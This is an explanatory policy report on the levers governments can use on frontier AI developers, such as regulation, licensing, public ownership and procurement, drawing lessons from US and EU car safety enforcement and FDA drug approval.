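# Steering private AI developers beyond regulation: public ownership, public provision and other levers

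## The tools a government has over a private industry

Governments change what private companies do by writing rules and fining the firms that break them, but also by buying goods, taxing some products and subsidising others, holding shares, and running services themselves. Political scientists call these levers policy instruments. Howlett's *What Is a Policy Instrument?* defines them as techniques of governing that either use the authority of the state or deliberately hold it back.

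A handful of private companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, so which levers suit AI is now a practical question. These frontier developers include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Much of the debate about them concerns rules and permits, as in the AI bills before the US Congress in late 2026, and public shareholdings have lately become part of it too. Governments have long used rules, permits and shareholdings, along with several other tools, on industries from banking to bus services.

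### Ten tools and four resources

| Tool | What the government does | Example from an ordinary industry | Main resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Sets binding rules on conduct and penalises breaches | A restaurant that stores meat too warm pays a fine | Authority |
| Licensing | Bans an activity or product unless an authority has first given permission | A bank may not take deposits until a regulator grants it a licence | Authority |
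| Price and access rules | Limits what a firm may charge and obliges it to serve all customers | An electricity network charges a capped tariff and must connect every household in its area | Authority |
| Liability | Makes a company pay, through the courts, for harm it causes | A ladder maker compensates a customer who fell when a rung broke | Authority |
| Tax | Charges people or firms for an activity, a product or a profit | A duty on cigarettes raises their price, and smokers buy fewer | Authority |
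| Procurement | Buys goods and writes terms into the contract | A city buys only buses that meet its own emissions limit | Money |
| Subsidy | Pays firms, or lends to them cheaply, to do something they otherwise would not | A ministry pays farmers to leave strips of land for wildlife | Money |
| Public ownership | Holds some or all of a company's shares | The French state owns the electricity company EDF | Organisation |
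| Public provision | Produces a good or runs a service through a public body | A town runs its own waterworks | Organisation |
| Information | Publishes facts about products, or makes firms publish them | A health department posts inspection grades for restaurants | Information |

Under regulation, a company may act without prior approval and officials have to catch it if it breaks a rule, whereas under licensing it must wait for approval and may not act if the authority does nothing. Nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets to the state, is the fullest form of public ownership.

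The right-hand column follows *Tools of Government* (1983), in which Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, sorts tools by which of four resources a government draws on. "Nodality" is a government's central position in a network of information, which lets it give information to people and receive it from them. Authority is the legal power to command and forbid. "Treasure" is the money a government can use to buy and to finance. Organisation is the staff and equipment that a government directs itself.

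Some of these placements are debatable. A tax resembles the money tools because it works through prices, but it relies on authority, since the government has to order people to pay it. A label that the law requires a manufacturer to print combines information and authority. The classification of ownership depends on the size of the holding. A state that owns all of a power company can appoint its directors and, through them, direct its managers, which is organisation in Hood's sense, while a 2% stake without a vote is little more than an investment.

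A government can use each resource both to act on the world and to find out what is happening in it, as Page and McLean (2025) explain in *Christopher Hood*, a memoir for the British Academy. A regulator can demand records, a large customer can test the goods before paying, a shareholder with a board seat sees the board's papers, and a public laboratory employs people who understand the product. Finding things out may matter more than acting in AI, where the companies know far more about their models than any official does.

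Hood made modest claims for his list of tools. Page and McLean recall him asking whether collecting tools was any more useful than collecting stamps, and answering that the list would mostly help people make sense of complexity and might get policymakers to think a bit harder. The list includes no predictions about which tool will work.

Once a government has picked a tool, it may still rely on others to do the work. Salamon (2001), in *The New Governance and the Tools of Public Action*, estimated the scale of each tool in US federal activity in 1999. Goods and services the government delivered directly came to $187 billion, about 5% of the $3.6 trillion total. Tax breaks made up 17%, loan guarantees 7%, and contracting and regulation just under 6% each. The total is rough because it adds money spent to money guaranteed, but individual fields show the same pattern. Public housing accounted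 for $6 billion of the $333 billion in federal housing activity, and guarantees on private loans accounted for $188 billion.

Indirect tools of this kind give outsiders considerable discretion. Salamon observes that under a loan guarantee, the lending officers of commercial banks carry out the government's programme and bring their own priorities to it. In Tucson, Arizona, the state contracted with a private nonprofit to manage publicly financed mental health care, and the nonprofit dealt with more than twenty other agencies that saw the patients. Almost any tool applied to AI would probably give outsiders similar discretion, because many of the people best able to test a frontier model work for the company that built it.

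### Why a government might intervene in AI

Economists usually want a reason before a government interferes in a sale between a willing buyer and seller. Four reasons come up for AI, and they call for different tools.

A sale can hurt people who took no part in it, a side effect economists call an externality. The textbook case is a factory that pollutes a river. Similarly, an AI model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms patients who never bought the model. The developers do not deny the danger. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock-market listing, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Competition does not prevent this kind of harm and could make it worse. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026),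 Sarah Kreps of Cornell University wondered whether American developers would loosen their safeguards as they face Chinese models that answer almost anything.

Regulation, licensing, liability and tax can all make the company bear the cost of such harm, but each depends on conditions that may not hold. A tax requires a harm that can be measured in units, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, and most AI harms can't be. Liability requires a victim who can trace the injury to its source and a defendant with enough money to pay. Regulation works only if officials know what to require. Licensing also depends on that knowledge, but officials make the decision before release, which matters a lot if the harm would be irreversible. Public ownership helps here only if the owner is willing to vote for less profit.

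Buyers, too, may be unable to judge what they are getting. Nobody can tell whether a pill is safe by looking at it, and a school or clinic paying for an AI model has much the same problem. The lightest remedy is to give buyers information, such as published test results or a standard label. Where the tests are too technical for most buyers, licensing lets an expert body judge for them, and liability gives the seller a reason to check before selling. Procurement can help indirectly if a government tests models before it buys and other customers copy its choice, but a tax does not help.

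Market power is the third reason. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and a few large suppliers can raise prices or refuse customers. Kalash (2026) notes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that US regulators have already scrutinised Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia on competition grounds. Price and access rules suit this case, as does competition law, the branch of regulation that lets authorities block mergers and punish abuses. Public provision gives customers an alternative supplier. Licensing may worsen the problem, because an established company can afford an application more easily than a newcomer can.

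Finally, AI could create enormous wealth that goes mostly to founders, investors and the owners of data centres, even if every model were perfectly safe. Taxes address this most directly. Public ownership can also spread the wealth if a fund pays the returns to citizens or spends them on public services, which is the idea behind several of the 2026 proposals for public stakes in AI companies. Public provision and subsidies can widen access to the technology. Safety rules and liability do little to change who receives the wealth.

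A tool that serves one of these ends can damage another. For example, a stake that a government took to share out the gains might weaken its rules against harm. Kalash, a fellow at a Canadian policy institute, favours small public stakes without voting rights, but concedes that governments might be more reluctant to investigate AI companies in which they hold shares. Kalash thinks no government can credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without strict separation between the offices. Kalash reasons from incentives and cites no cases, but the incentive is real enough to take seriously in any design.

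### What national AI strategies propose

National AI strategies include research funding more often than regulation. For *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), two researchers coded national AI strategies for the policy instruments they contained. Research funding appeared in 95% of the strategies, training programmes in 85%, regulatory frameworks in 75%, technical standards in 60%, direct investment in AI companies in 55% and tax incentives in 40%.

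These figures are less precise than they look. The sample table lists twenty strategies, so 55% means eleven countries. All twenty date from 2017 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, when governments saw AI mainly as a field of research to promote. "Direct investment" is undefined and missing from the study's own list of coded instruments, so it might cover grants as well as shares. Public procurement is on that list but has no percentage. Azin and Zandhessami counted an instrument whenever a strategy included it, whether or not the government ever used it, and they acknowledge this limitation. The study is decent evidence that state investment in AI companies was already a common idea five years ago, but it cannot show how many governments bought shares.

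### Who controls the leading developers

How well a tool works on a company depends partly on who holds power inside it, and several frontier developers have unusual governance structures. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This form tends to give the board more power relative to shareholders. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's version gives the company wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

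A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. By the end of that year the Foundation's holding, including rights to further shares, was worth about $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation has strong formal control, but at the outset seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly overseeing themselves.

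Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, a debut that was set to make it the most valuable of all public benefit corporations, in the account of The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Lichtenberg worked through the company's five classes of share:

- Class A is the only class on sale to the public. However many Class A shares exist, together they carry at most 49.9% of the vote.
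- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the vote and no claim on profits. It belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. If most of them cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as Class A, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days.
- Class T, also a single share, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with five seats for trustees, elect a majority of the board. It never expires.
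- Class N carries no votes except where the law requires them. Its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- Class E is the remaining class, and it too is closed to public buyers.

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which comes to roughly a tenth of the company between them.

A government could buy every Class A share in Anthropic on the market, and the founders could still outvote it if they agreed among themselves. The purchase would give the government a share of the gains. To control the company, it would need either a special share, which Anthropic would have to grant, or a law.

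The other large American developers have ordinary corporate charters, but ordinary shareholders have little more say in them. Google DeepMind is a division of Google and has no shares of its own. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes in its listed parent, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes in Meta, also a listed company, through the same kind of shares. SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and went public in June (Landymore, 2026, *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*). Musk controls more than 80% of SpaceX's votes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*, compared with about a fifth at the carmaker Tesla. Talks to merge the two companies ended on 7 December.

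The main Chinese developers are also mostly private-sector companies. Alibaba has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. ByteDance, which owns TikTok's Chinese sister app, is unlisted. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls it. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Chinese state has strong control over all of them without owning a majority, because a company must file a public chatbot with the internet regulator and pass its security assessment before launch.

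## How car safety is enforced: self-certification and recalls

Unlike a Chinese chatbot developer, an American carmaker can sell a new model before any official has looked at it. Under a system called self-certification, the carmaker itself declares that the car meets federal safety standards. The government checks a sample of cars afterwards and makes companies repair cars that turn out to be dangerous. This system has run for almost sixty years, long enough to see which problems it catches and misses.

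### From federal standard to free repair

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces them. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. The first came out in February 1967, and they now cover many features, including brakes, door locks, seat belts and roof strength. New standards arrive slowly. A 2024 rule gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit automatic emergency braking, and NHTSA then moved to give them more time, as announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

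Car safety standards must be written in objective terms, so a carmaker can know in advance whether its car will pass. Officials would struggle to write such a standard for frontier AI models, because experts do not agree on a test that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones.

The law requires the maker to take "reasonable care" when it certifies a car, but largely leaves the method to the company. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the test procedures in the standards apply to the agency's own checks, which began in 1968. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency buys cars from dealerships, so that it tests what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a car fails, the maker can examine it and question the laboratory staff before the agency decides whether to press for a recall.

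A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, because no standard covers every part. The Safety Act therefore also requires makers to fix safety defects, and NHTSA finds these mainly through reports. Owners send in complaints. Since 2000, when Firestone tyres were failing on Ford vehicles, the law has also required makers to submit early-warning data, such as warranty figures and claims for deaths and injuries. A case then goes through up to four stages:

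1. Staff screen the reports for patterns. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation, as *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall* makes clear, and anyone can petition for one.
2. In a preliminary evaluation, the agency sends the maker questions and gives it about six weeks to answer. Older slides from NHTSA set a target of four months for this stage, after which the agency closes the case, gets a recall or investigates further.
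3. An engineering analysis goes deeper into the technical cause, with a target of twelve months. The agency can use its own research and test centre, which NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists among the aids to its investigators.
4. In a recall, the maker notifies the owners and usually repairs the cars free of charge. If it refuses, the agency can order the recall after a public hearing and enforce the order in court.

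Few cases reach an order. In most recalls the maker itself decides that a defect exists, according to *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, an industry guide by the law firm Honigman. Makers must by law report defects, and hiding one can lead to a civil penalty of up to $27,168 per violation, with a cap of about $135.8 million for a related series. (The guide prints the cap as $135,828, apparently omitting the last three digits, since Congress set it at $105 million in 2015 and it has risen with inflation.) That cap is small for a company that sells millions of cars a year, so the fine alone probably does not explain why makers report defects.

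The defects office is also small. NHTSA puts its staff at more than 90 people, in a country with well over 250 million registered vehicles, so the office depends on carmakers to do most of the searching for defects. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), a report by the transport department's inspector general, criticised how the office sets its priorities.

### Type approval in Europe

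In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a model. It submits a representative car to an authority in one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and a designated laboratory tests the car. If it passes, the authority issues a type approval that every other member state must accept. The carmaker then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type, so even the European system relies on self-certification for individual cars.

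Type approval can stop a bad design before anyone buys it. But it relies on tests of a few cars at one point in time, the maker pays the laboratory, and the maker can choose which country to apply in. It also failed to catch Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the emissions test and reduced emissions only while it was running. Since 2020, EU law has required national authorities to test cars already on the market as well, which brings Europe closer to American practice.

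The EU had about 45 road deaths per million people in 2024 and the United States about 115. This difference does not by itself show which system is better, because Americans drive much further, often in heavier vehicles, and the two places have different roads, speed limits and driving tests.

### Ratings, insurers and lawsuits

Carmakers also face pressure from buyers. Since 1979 NHTSA has crash-tested new cars and published the results. For years it ran the frontal test at 35 miles per hour, while the legal standard required only 30, so a car could meet the standard and still score poorly. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a study for NHTSA, credits the ratings with improvements that saved the lives of belted occupants in cars, although the agency's evaluations found no such effect for pickup trucks, SUVs and vans.

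Insurers pay for crashes, so they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs its own crash tests. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Most of the luxury cars in the first batch did badly, although all were legal to sell, and carmakers redesigned later models to pass. A private body can add a test like this far faster than NHTSA can write a standard. But it cannot take a car off the market, and its ratings influence carmakers only when buyers care about them.

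Injured people can also sue. Under the Safety Act, meeting a federal standard does not excuse a maker from liability, so a jury can find a compliant car defective. In a lawsuit, a court can also make a company hand over internal documents, which is how lawyers for a bereaved family helped to expose General Motors' faulty ignition switches.

### How much safer cars became

In 1966 about 5.5 people died on US roads per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. By the first half of 2026 the rate had fallen by just over 80%, to 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Not all of this fall is due to the Safety Act. The rate had already dropped from about 24 in the early 1920s, before any federal standard existed, and roads, medicine and the mix of drivers have all changed since 1966.

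Kahane tried to isolate the part due to the vehicles. Since 1975 NHTSA has compared the crash records of models built just before and just after they received a new safety feature, and Kahane combined the resulting estimates. For every 1,000 drivers killed in head-on crashes with other vehicles in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would cut deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts, if every driver wore one, would cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510. Airbags would cut those by a further 25.3%, to about 381.

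Kahane used records of fatal crashes to estimate how many lives car safety features had saved. If a car's safety features cut the risk of death by a fraction *e*, then *D* deaths in such cars imply that *D*/(1 − *e*) people would have died without them. The difference between estimated and actual deaths, summed from 1960 to 2012, came to 613,501 lives. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of these, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

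By this estimate, the risk of death in the average vehicle on the road would have fallen by 56% between 1960 and 2012 if drivers, roads and medicine had stayed the same. Changes other than those to vehicles cut the risk by 57%. Together, the two reductions leave 19% of the original death rate (0.44 × 0.43), which matches the actual fall among people in cars and light trucks.

The total includes equipment that makers fitted before a standard required it, or that no standard ever required. Some of that equipment would have come without regulation, so the total is not an estimate of what regulation achieved. Federal standards had put seat belts in cars, but getting their full benefit also took state laws requiring people to wear them. The only sudden improvement in vehicle safety came between 1984 and 1988, when those laws got millions of people to wear their belts.

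The best-known challenge came from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that people have less reason to drive carefully, and may drive faster, when they are less likely to die in a crash. To test this, Peltzman fitted an equation to death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers, and used it to predict the rates after the standards took effect. Total deaths were about as high as predicted. Fewer car occupants died than predicted but more pedestrians did, and Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had cancelled the whole benefit of the standards.

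The sociologist Leon Robertson replied in 1977 that Peltzman's data included motorcycles and other vehicles that the standards did not cover. The data also ended in 1972, when many cars on the road predated the standards. Kahane's figures suggest that even by 1975 the risk in the average vehicle had fallen by less than 10%, which is hard to detect in national death rates.

Later studies disagree about how much drivers offset safety features by driving more dangerously. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found that belt use saved lives, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. Clifford Winston and colleagues (2006) did find signs of an offset among drivers with airbags and antilock brakes, who had no fewer collisions or injuries than drivers without them. Some offset is plausible, especially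 for features drivers can feel, such as better brakes, but a complete offset is much harder to reconcile with the long fall in deaths. Kahane's method would not detect a partial offset, because if people crashed more often in safer cars, the formula would count the survivors of those extra crashes as lives saved.

Recent figures are another reason not to credit the car alone. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the death rate at 1.08 in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. The rate ended slightly higher even though the cars on the road got newer and better equipped over those eleven years.

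### Takata

Takata's airbags got past nearly all of these safeguards. Takata, a Japanese supplier, filled its airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity. The degraded chemical burns too fast, bursting the metal inflator and spraying fragments at the driver or passenger. From 2000, Takata gave carmakers falsified test data, which they relied on when buying the parts.

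A Takata airbag inflator burst in a Honda in 2004, and Honda began a recall of about 4,000 cars in 2008. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2009 into whether that recall was wide enough, closed it the next year, and did not open a broad investigation until 2014. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in January 2017 and went bankrupt that summer. By early 2018, the US recalls covered an estimated 37 million vehicles, and the inflators had killed 15 people in the country and injured more than 220. The US death toll has since reached at least 28.

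The recalls were slow to get the defective inflators off the road. By autumn 2017, nearly nine years after the first recall, carmakers had replaced only about 43% of the recalled inflators. Replacement parts were scarce, and many of the cars had been resold, so recall letters went to people who no longer owned them. As late as May 2024, Nissan told the owners of about 84,000 older vehicles to stop driving them.

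Approval before sale would probably not have helped. Cars with European type approval had the same inflators, which could pass a test when new and become dangerous years later. Giving someone outside the company access to the raw test data might have helped, as might a regulator that followed up the first ruptures more aggressively.

### Cars that drive themselves

No federal standard yet governs how a self-driving car must behave on the road, and NHTSA does not approve one before it starts carrying passengers, though some states require permits. Officials want to finalise such requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). For now the agency relies on its powers over defects and on informal pressure. In July 2026, for example, its head told companies to fix a "clear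 pattern" of problems, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

NHTSA needs to know about crashes to find defects, so in 2021 it issued a general order requiring named companies to report crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current terms. A crash counts if the car's driving automation system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

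| | Driver assistance (a person must supervise) | Automated driving (the system does all the driving) |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle needs towing |
| Report the following month | Nothing further | Most other crashes with property damage |
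| Crashes NHTSA expects to hear of each year | 3,704 | 5,425 |

As of May 2026, the order named 106 companies, and NHTSA was seeking approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The agency says the reports have informed numerous investigations. In a recent case, it is examining openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

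Outsiders can learn less from the data. Companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA has declined to require mileage because it sees the order as an early-warning system. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold business secrets. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found such redactions in the federal records of crashes that involved Tesla's driver-assistance systems. NHTSA has also acknowledged that companies have sometimes reported crashes under the wrong type of system.

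Once the agency or the maker finds a software defect, the maker can fix it much faster than Takata's airbags could be replaced, by sending new code to every connected car. The law still treats this as a recall and requires the same public filings. Tesla recalled about two million cars this way in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. But NHTSA does not approve fixes before they go out, and in April 2024, after further crashes in updated cars, it opened an investigation into whether Tesla's fix had worked. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers could replace a faulty version just as quickly. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies.

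## How medicines are controlled: approval before sale

Governments control medicines before sale because a recall does little to help someone who has already taken a dangerous drug. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and works, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

Suppose a company has a new pill for arthritis pain. Before testing it on people, the company must send the FDA the results of its animal tests, details of how it makes the pill, and a plan for the first trial. The agency then has 30 days to object, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, and can impose a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face unreasonable risk. Holds are rare. A review board of scientists and laypeople must also approve the trial.

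Testing in people then goes through three phases, for which the FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the short-term side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Study side effects and look for early signs of benefit | About 33% |
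| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and collect most of the safety data | 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. In phase 3, researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, so that they can attribute a difference between the groups to the drug.

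The company then applies for approval. FDA statisticians receive records for individual patients and can redo the company's analysis. A similar outside check might have exposed Takata's falsified airbag data. The agency aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that period starts after a 60-day initial check. Even if the agency misses its deadline, the company can't sell the drug until it is approved.

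Approval covers particular uses, which the label lists along with doses and risks. The company may advertise the drug only for those uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others. Approval does not make a drug cheap or plentiful, so some governments manufacture insulin or order vaccines in advance.

Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of producing at least one case. If a million people take the drug, about 100 will have the side effect. Companies must report serious side effects, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily through MedWatch. The FDA usually responds by adding a warning to the label and rarely takes a drug off the market (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*).

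### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

Under a 1906 law, companies could sell a drug without showing officials any evidence, and the burden was on the government to prove in court that the label was false. Meadows describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. Prosecutors produced the death certificates of people who had taken it, but the jury still sided with the salesman.

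In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed 107 people, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But companies did not have to show that the drug worked, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, tested this law. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it because the safety evidence was mostly anecdotal. The company had nevertheless sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors as an experimental treatment, and about 20,000 patients took it. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports 17 affected US births.

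Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and misleading advertisements since 1959. The thalidomide scandal gave Kefauver's bill the support it needed, and Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. The amendments made several changes:

- Companies had to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies by qualified experts.
- The FDA had to approve a drug explicitly, so a company could no longer sell one because officials had run out of time.
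- People in trials had to give informed consent.
- Companies had to report serious side effects after sale and submit to regular factory inspections.
- The FDA had to go back and check whether drugs approved since 1938 worked.

The best-known change, requiring proof that a drug works, had little to do with the danger thalidomide posed, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. Reformers already wanted that rule and were able to pass it because of the scandal. The rules on consent and explicit approval addressed the danger more directly.

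Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. A car with a suspected defect normally stays on sale until someone shows it is dangerous, whereas an unproven drug stays off the market. Evidence about the dangers of frontier AI models is often inconclusive, so who bears the burden of proof would probably decide whether many of them could be sold.

### Weighing the two errors

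The FDA can approve a bad drug or withhold a good one. Making approval harder reduces the first error but increases the second, unless companies run larger trials. The trade-off can be written as an expected loss:

Expected loss = *p* × *a* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *W*

Here *p* is the probability that the drug is bad, *a* is the chance that a bad drug wins approval, and *H* is the harm it would do. *b* is the chance that the FDA rejects a good drug, and *W* is the health that patients would lose without it. By convention, trials hold *a* to 2.5% for every disease, however deadly.

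Critics suspect that regulators worry too much about *H*. Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, but not the people who die because they lacked a good one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, says they lie in an "invisible graveyard".

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what *a* should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. An earlier version with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method. Each disease gets a severity score from 0 to 1, based on deaths and years lived with disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of a bad drug score 0.07 whatever the disease, so withholding a good drug counts as about ten times as harmful as approving a bad one for pancreatic cancer, and about 0.7 times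 as harmful for prostate cancer.

The FDA in this model approves a drug if its trial score exceeds a cut-off. The score is the difference between the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard error, a measure of how much chance alone would move that difference. A useless drug scores 0 on average, and a good one scores some higher number, *m*, which grows with the size of the trial. If good and bad drugs are equally likely, as the model assumes, the best cut-off for a trial of a given size is

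*m*/2 − ln(*W*/*H*)/*m*

so it lies halfway between the two averages when the errors are equally costly, and lower when withholding a good drug is worse. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *m* about 2.83. The cut-off is then 1.42 − 0.82, or about 0.6, and a useless drug would exceed it by luck about 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, with 2,414 patients in each group, *m* is about 4.34 and the cut-off about 2.25, which a useless drug would exceed only 1.2% of the time.

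The method also chooses the size of the trial, because each extra patient makes the result more reliable but delays a good drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo's results include the following:

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best value of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
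| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the 2015 results, the usual 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

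The case for varying the threshold is strong, but the exact figures depend on debatable assumptions, such as the share of candidate drugs that are good. Most drugs that enter phase 3 fail, according to the FDA's figures. If only 30% of candidates were good, the same formula and trial size would give a threshold between 18% and 19% for pancreatic cancer.

A looser threshold could also change which drugs companies test. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) puts the cost of a phase 3 trial at $200 million. At a 2.5% threshold, a company that knew its drug was useless would profit on average from running the trial only if approval were worth more than $8 billion. At 27.9%, approval would need to be worth only about $720 million. The paper suggests that the FDA might loosen the threshold for less lucrative drugs, where companies have less incentive to test drugs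 they know are useless.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found roughly four times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not order Merck to change the label, so it negotiated, and the label did not include the risk until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo. Some 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by then. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

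Doctors' reports were a poor way to detect this. A doctor who sees a baby born without arms will look for a cause, but heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and few doctors would suspect a painkiller, so detecting the increase required a comparison group.

The FDA's defenders could say that Vioxx caused fewer stomach bleeds than older painkillers, and that a trial long enough to resolve the question of heart risk would have kept the drug from patients for years. In February 2005 the agency's outside advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, though it never did. The slow response after 2000 is harder to defend. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies, and told it to build a system that searches insurance and hospital records for signs of similar harm.

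### Approval on early signs

It can take years to learn whether a cancer drug helps people live longer. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA formalised in 1992, a company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that is likely to predict a real benefit. The company must still run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

Some surrogate measures are misleading, and some companies are slow to check whether their drugs actually help patients. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023 while its maker resisted withdrawal. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of 46 accelerated cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials.

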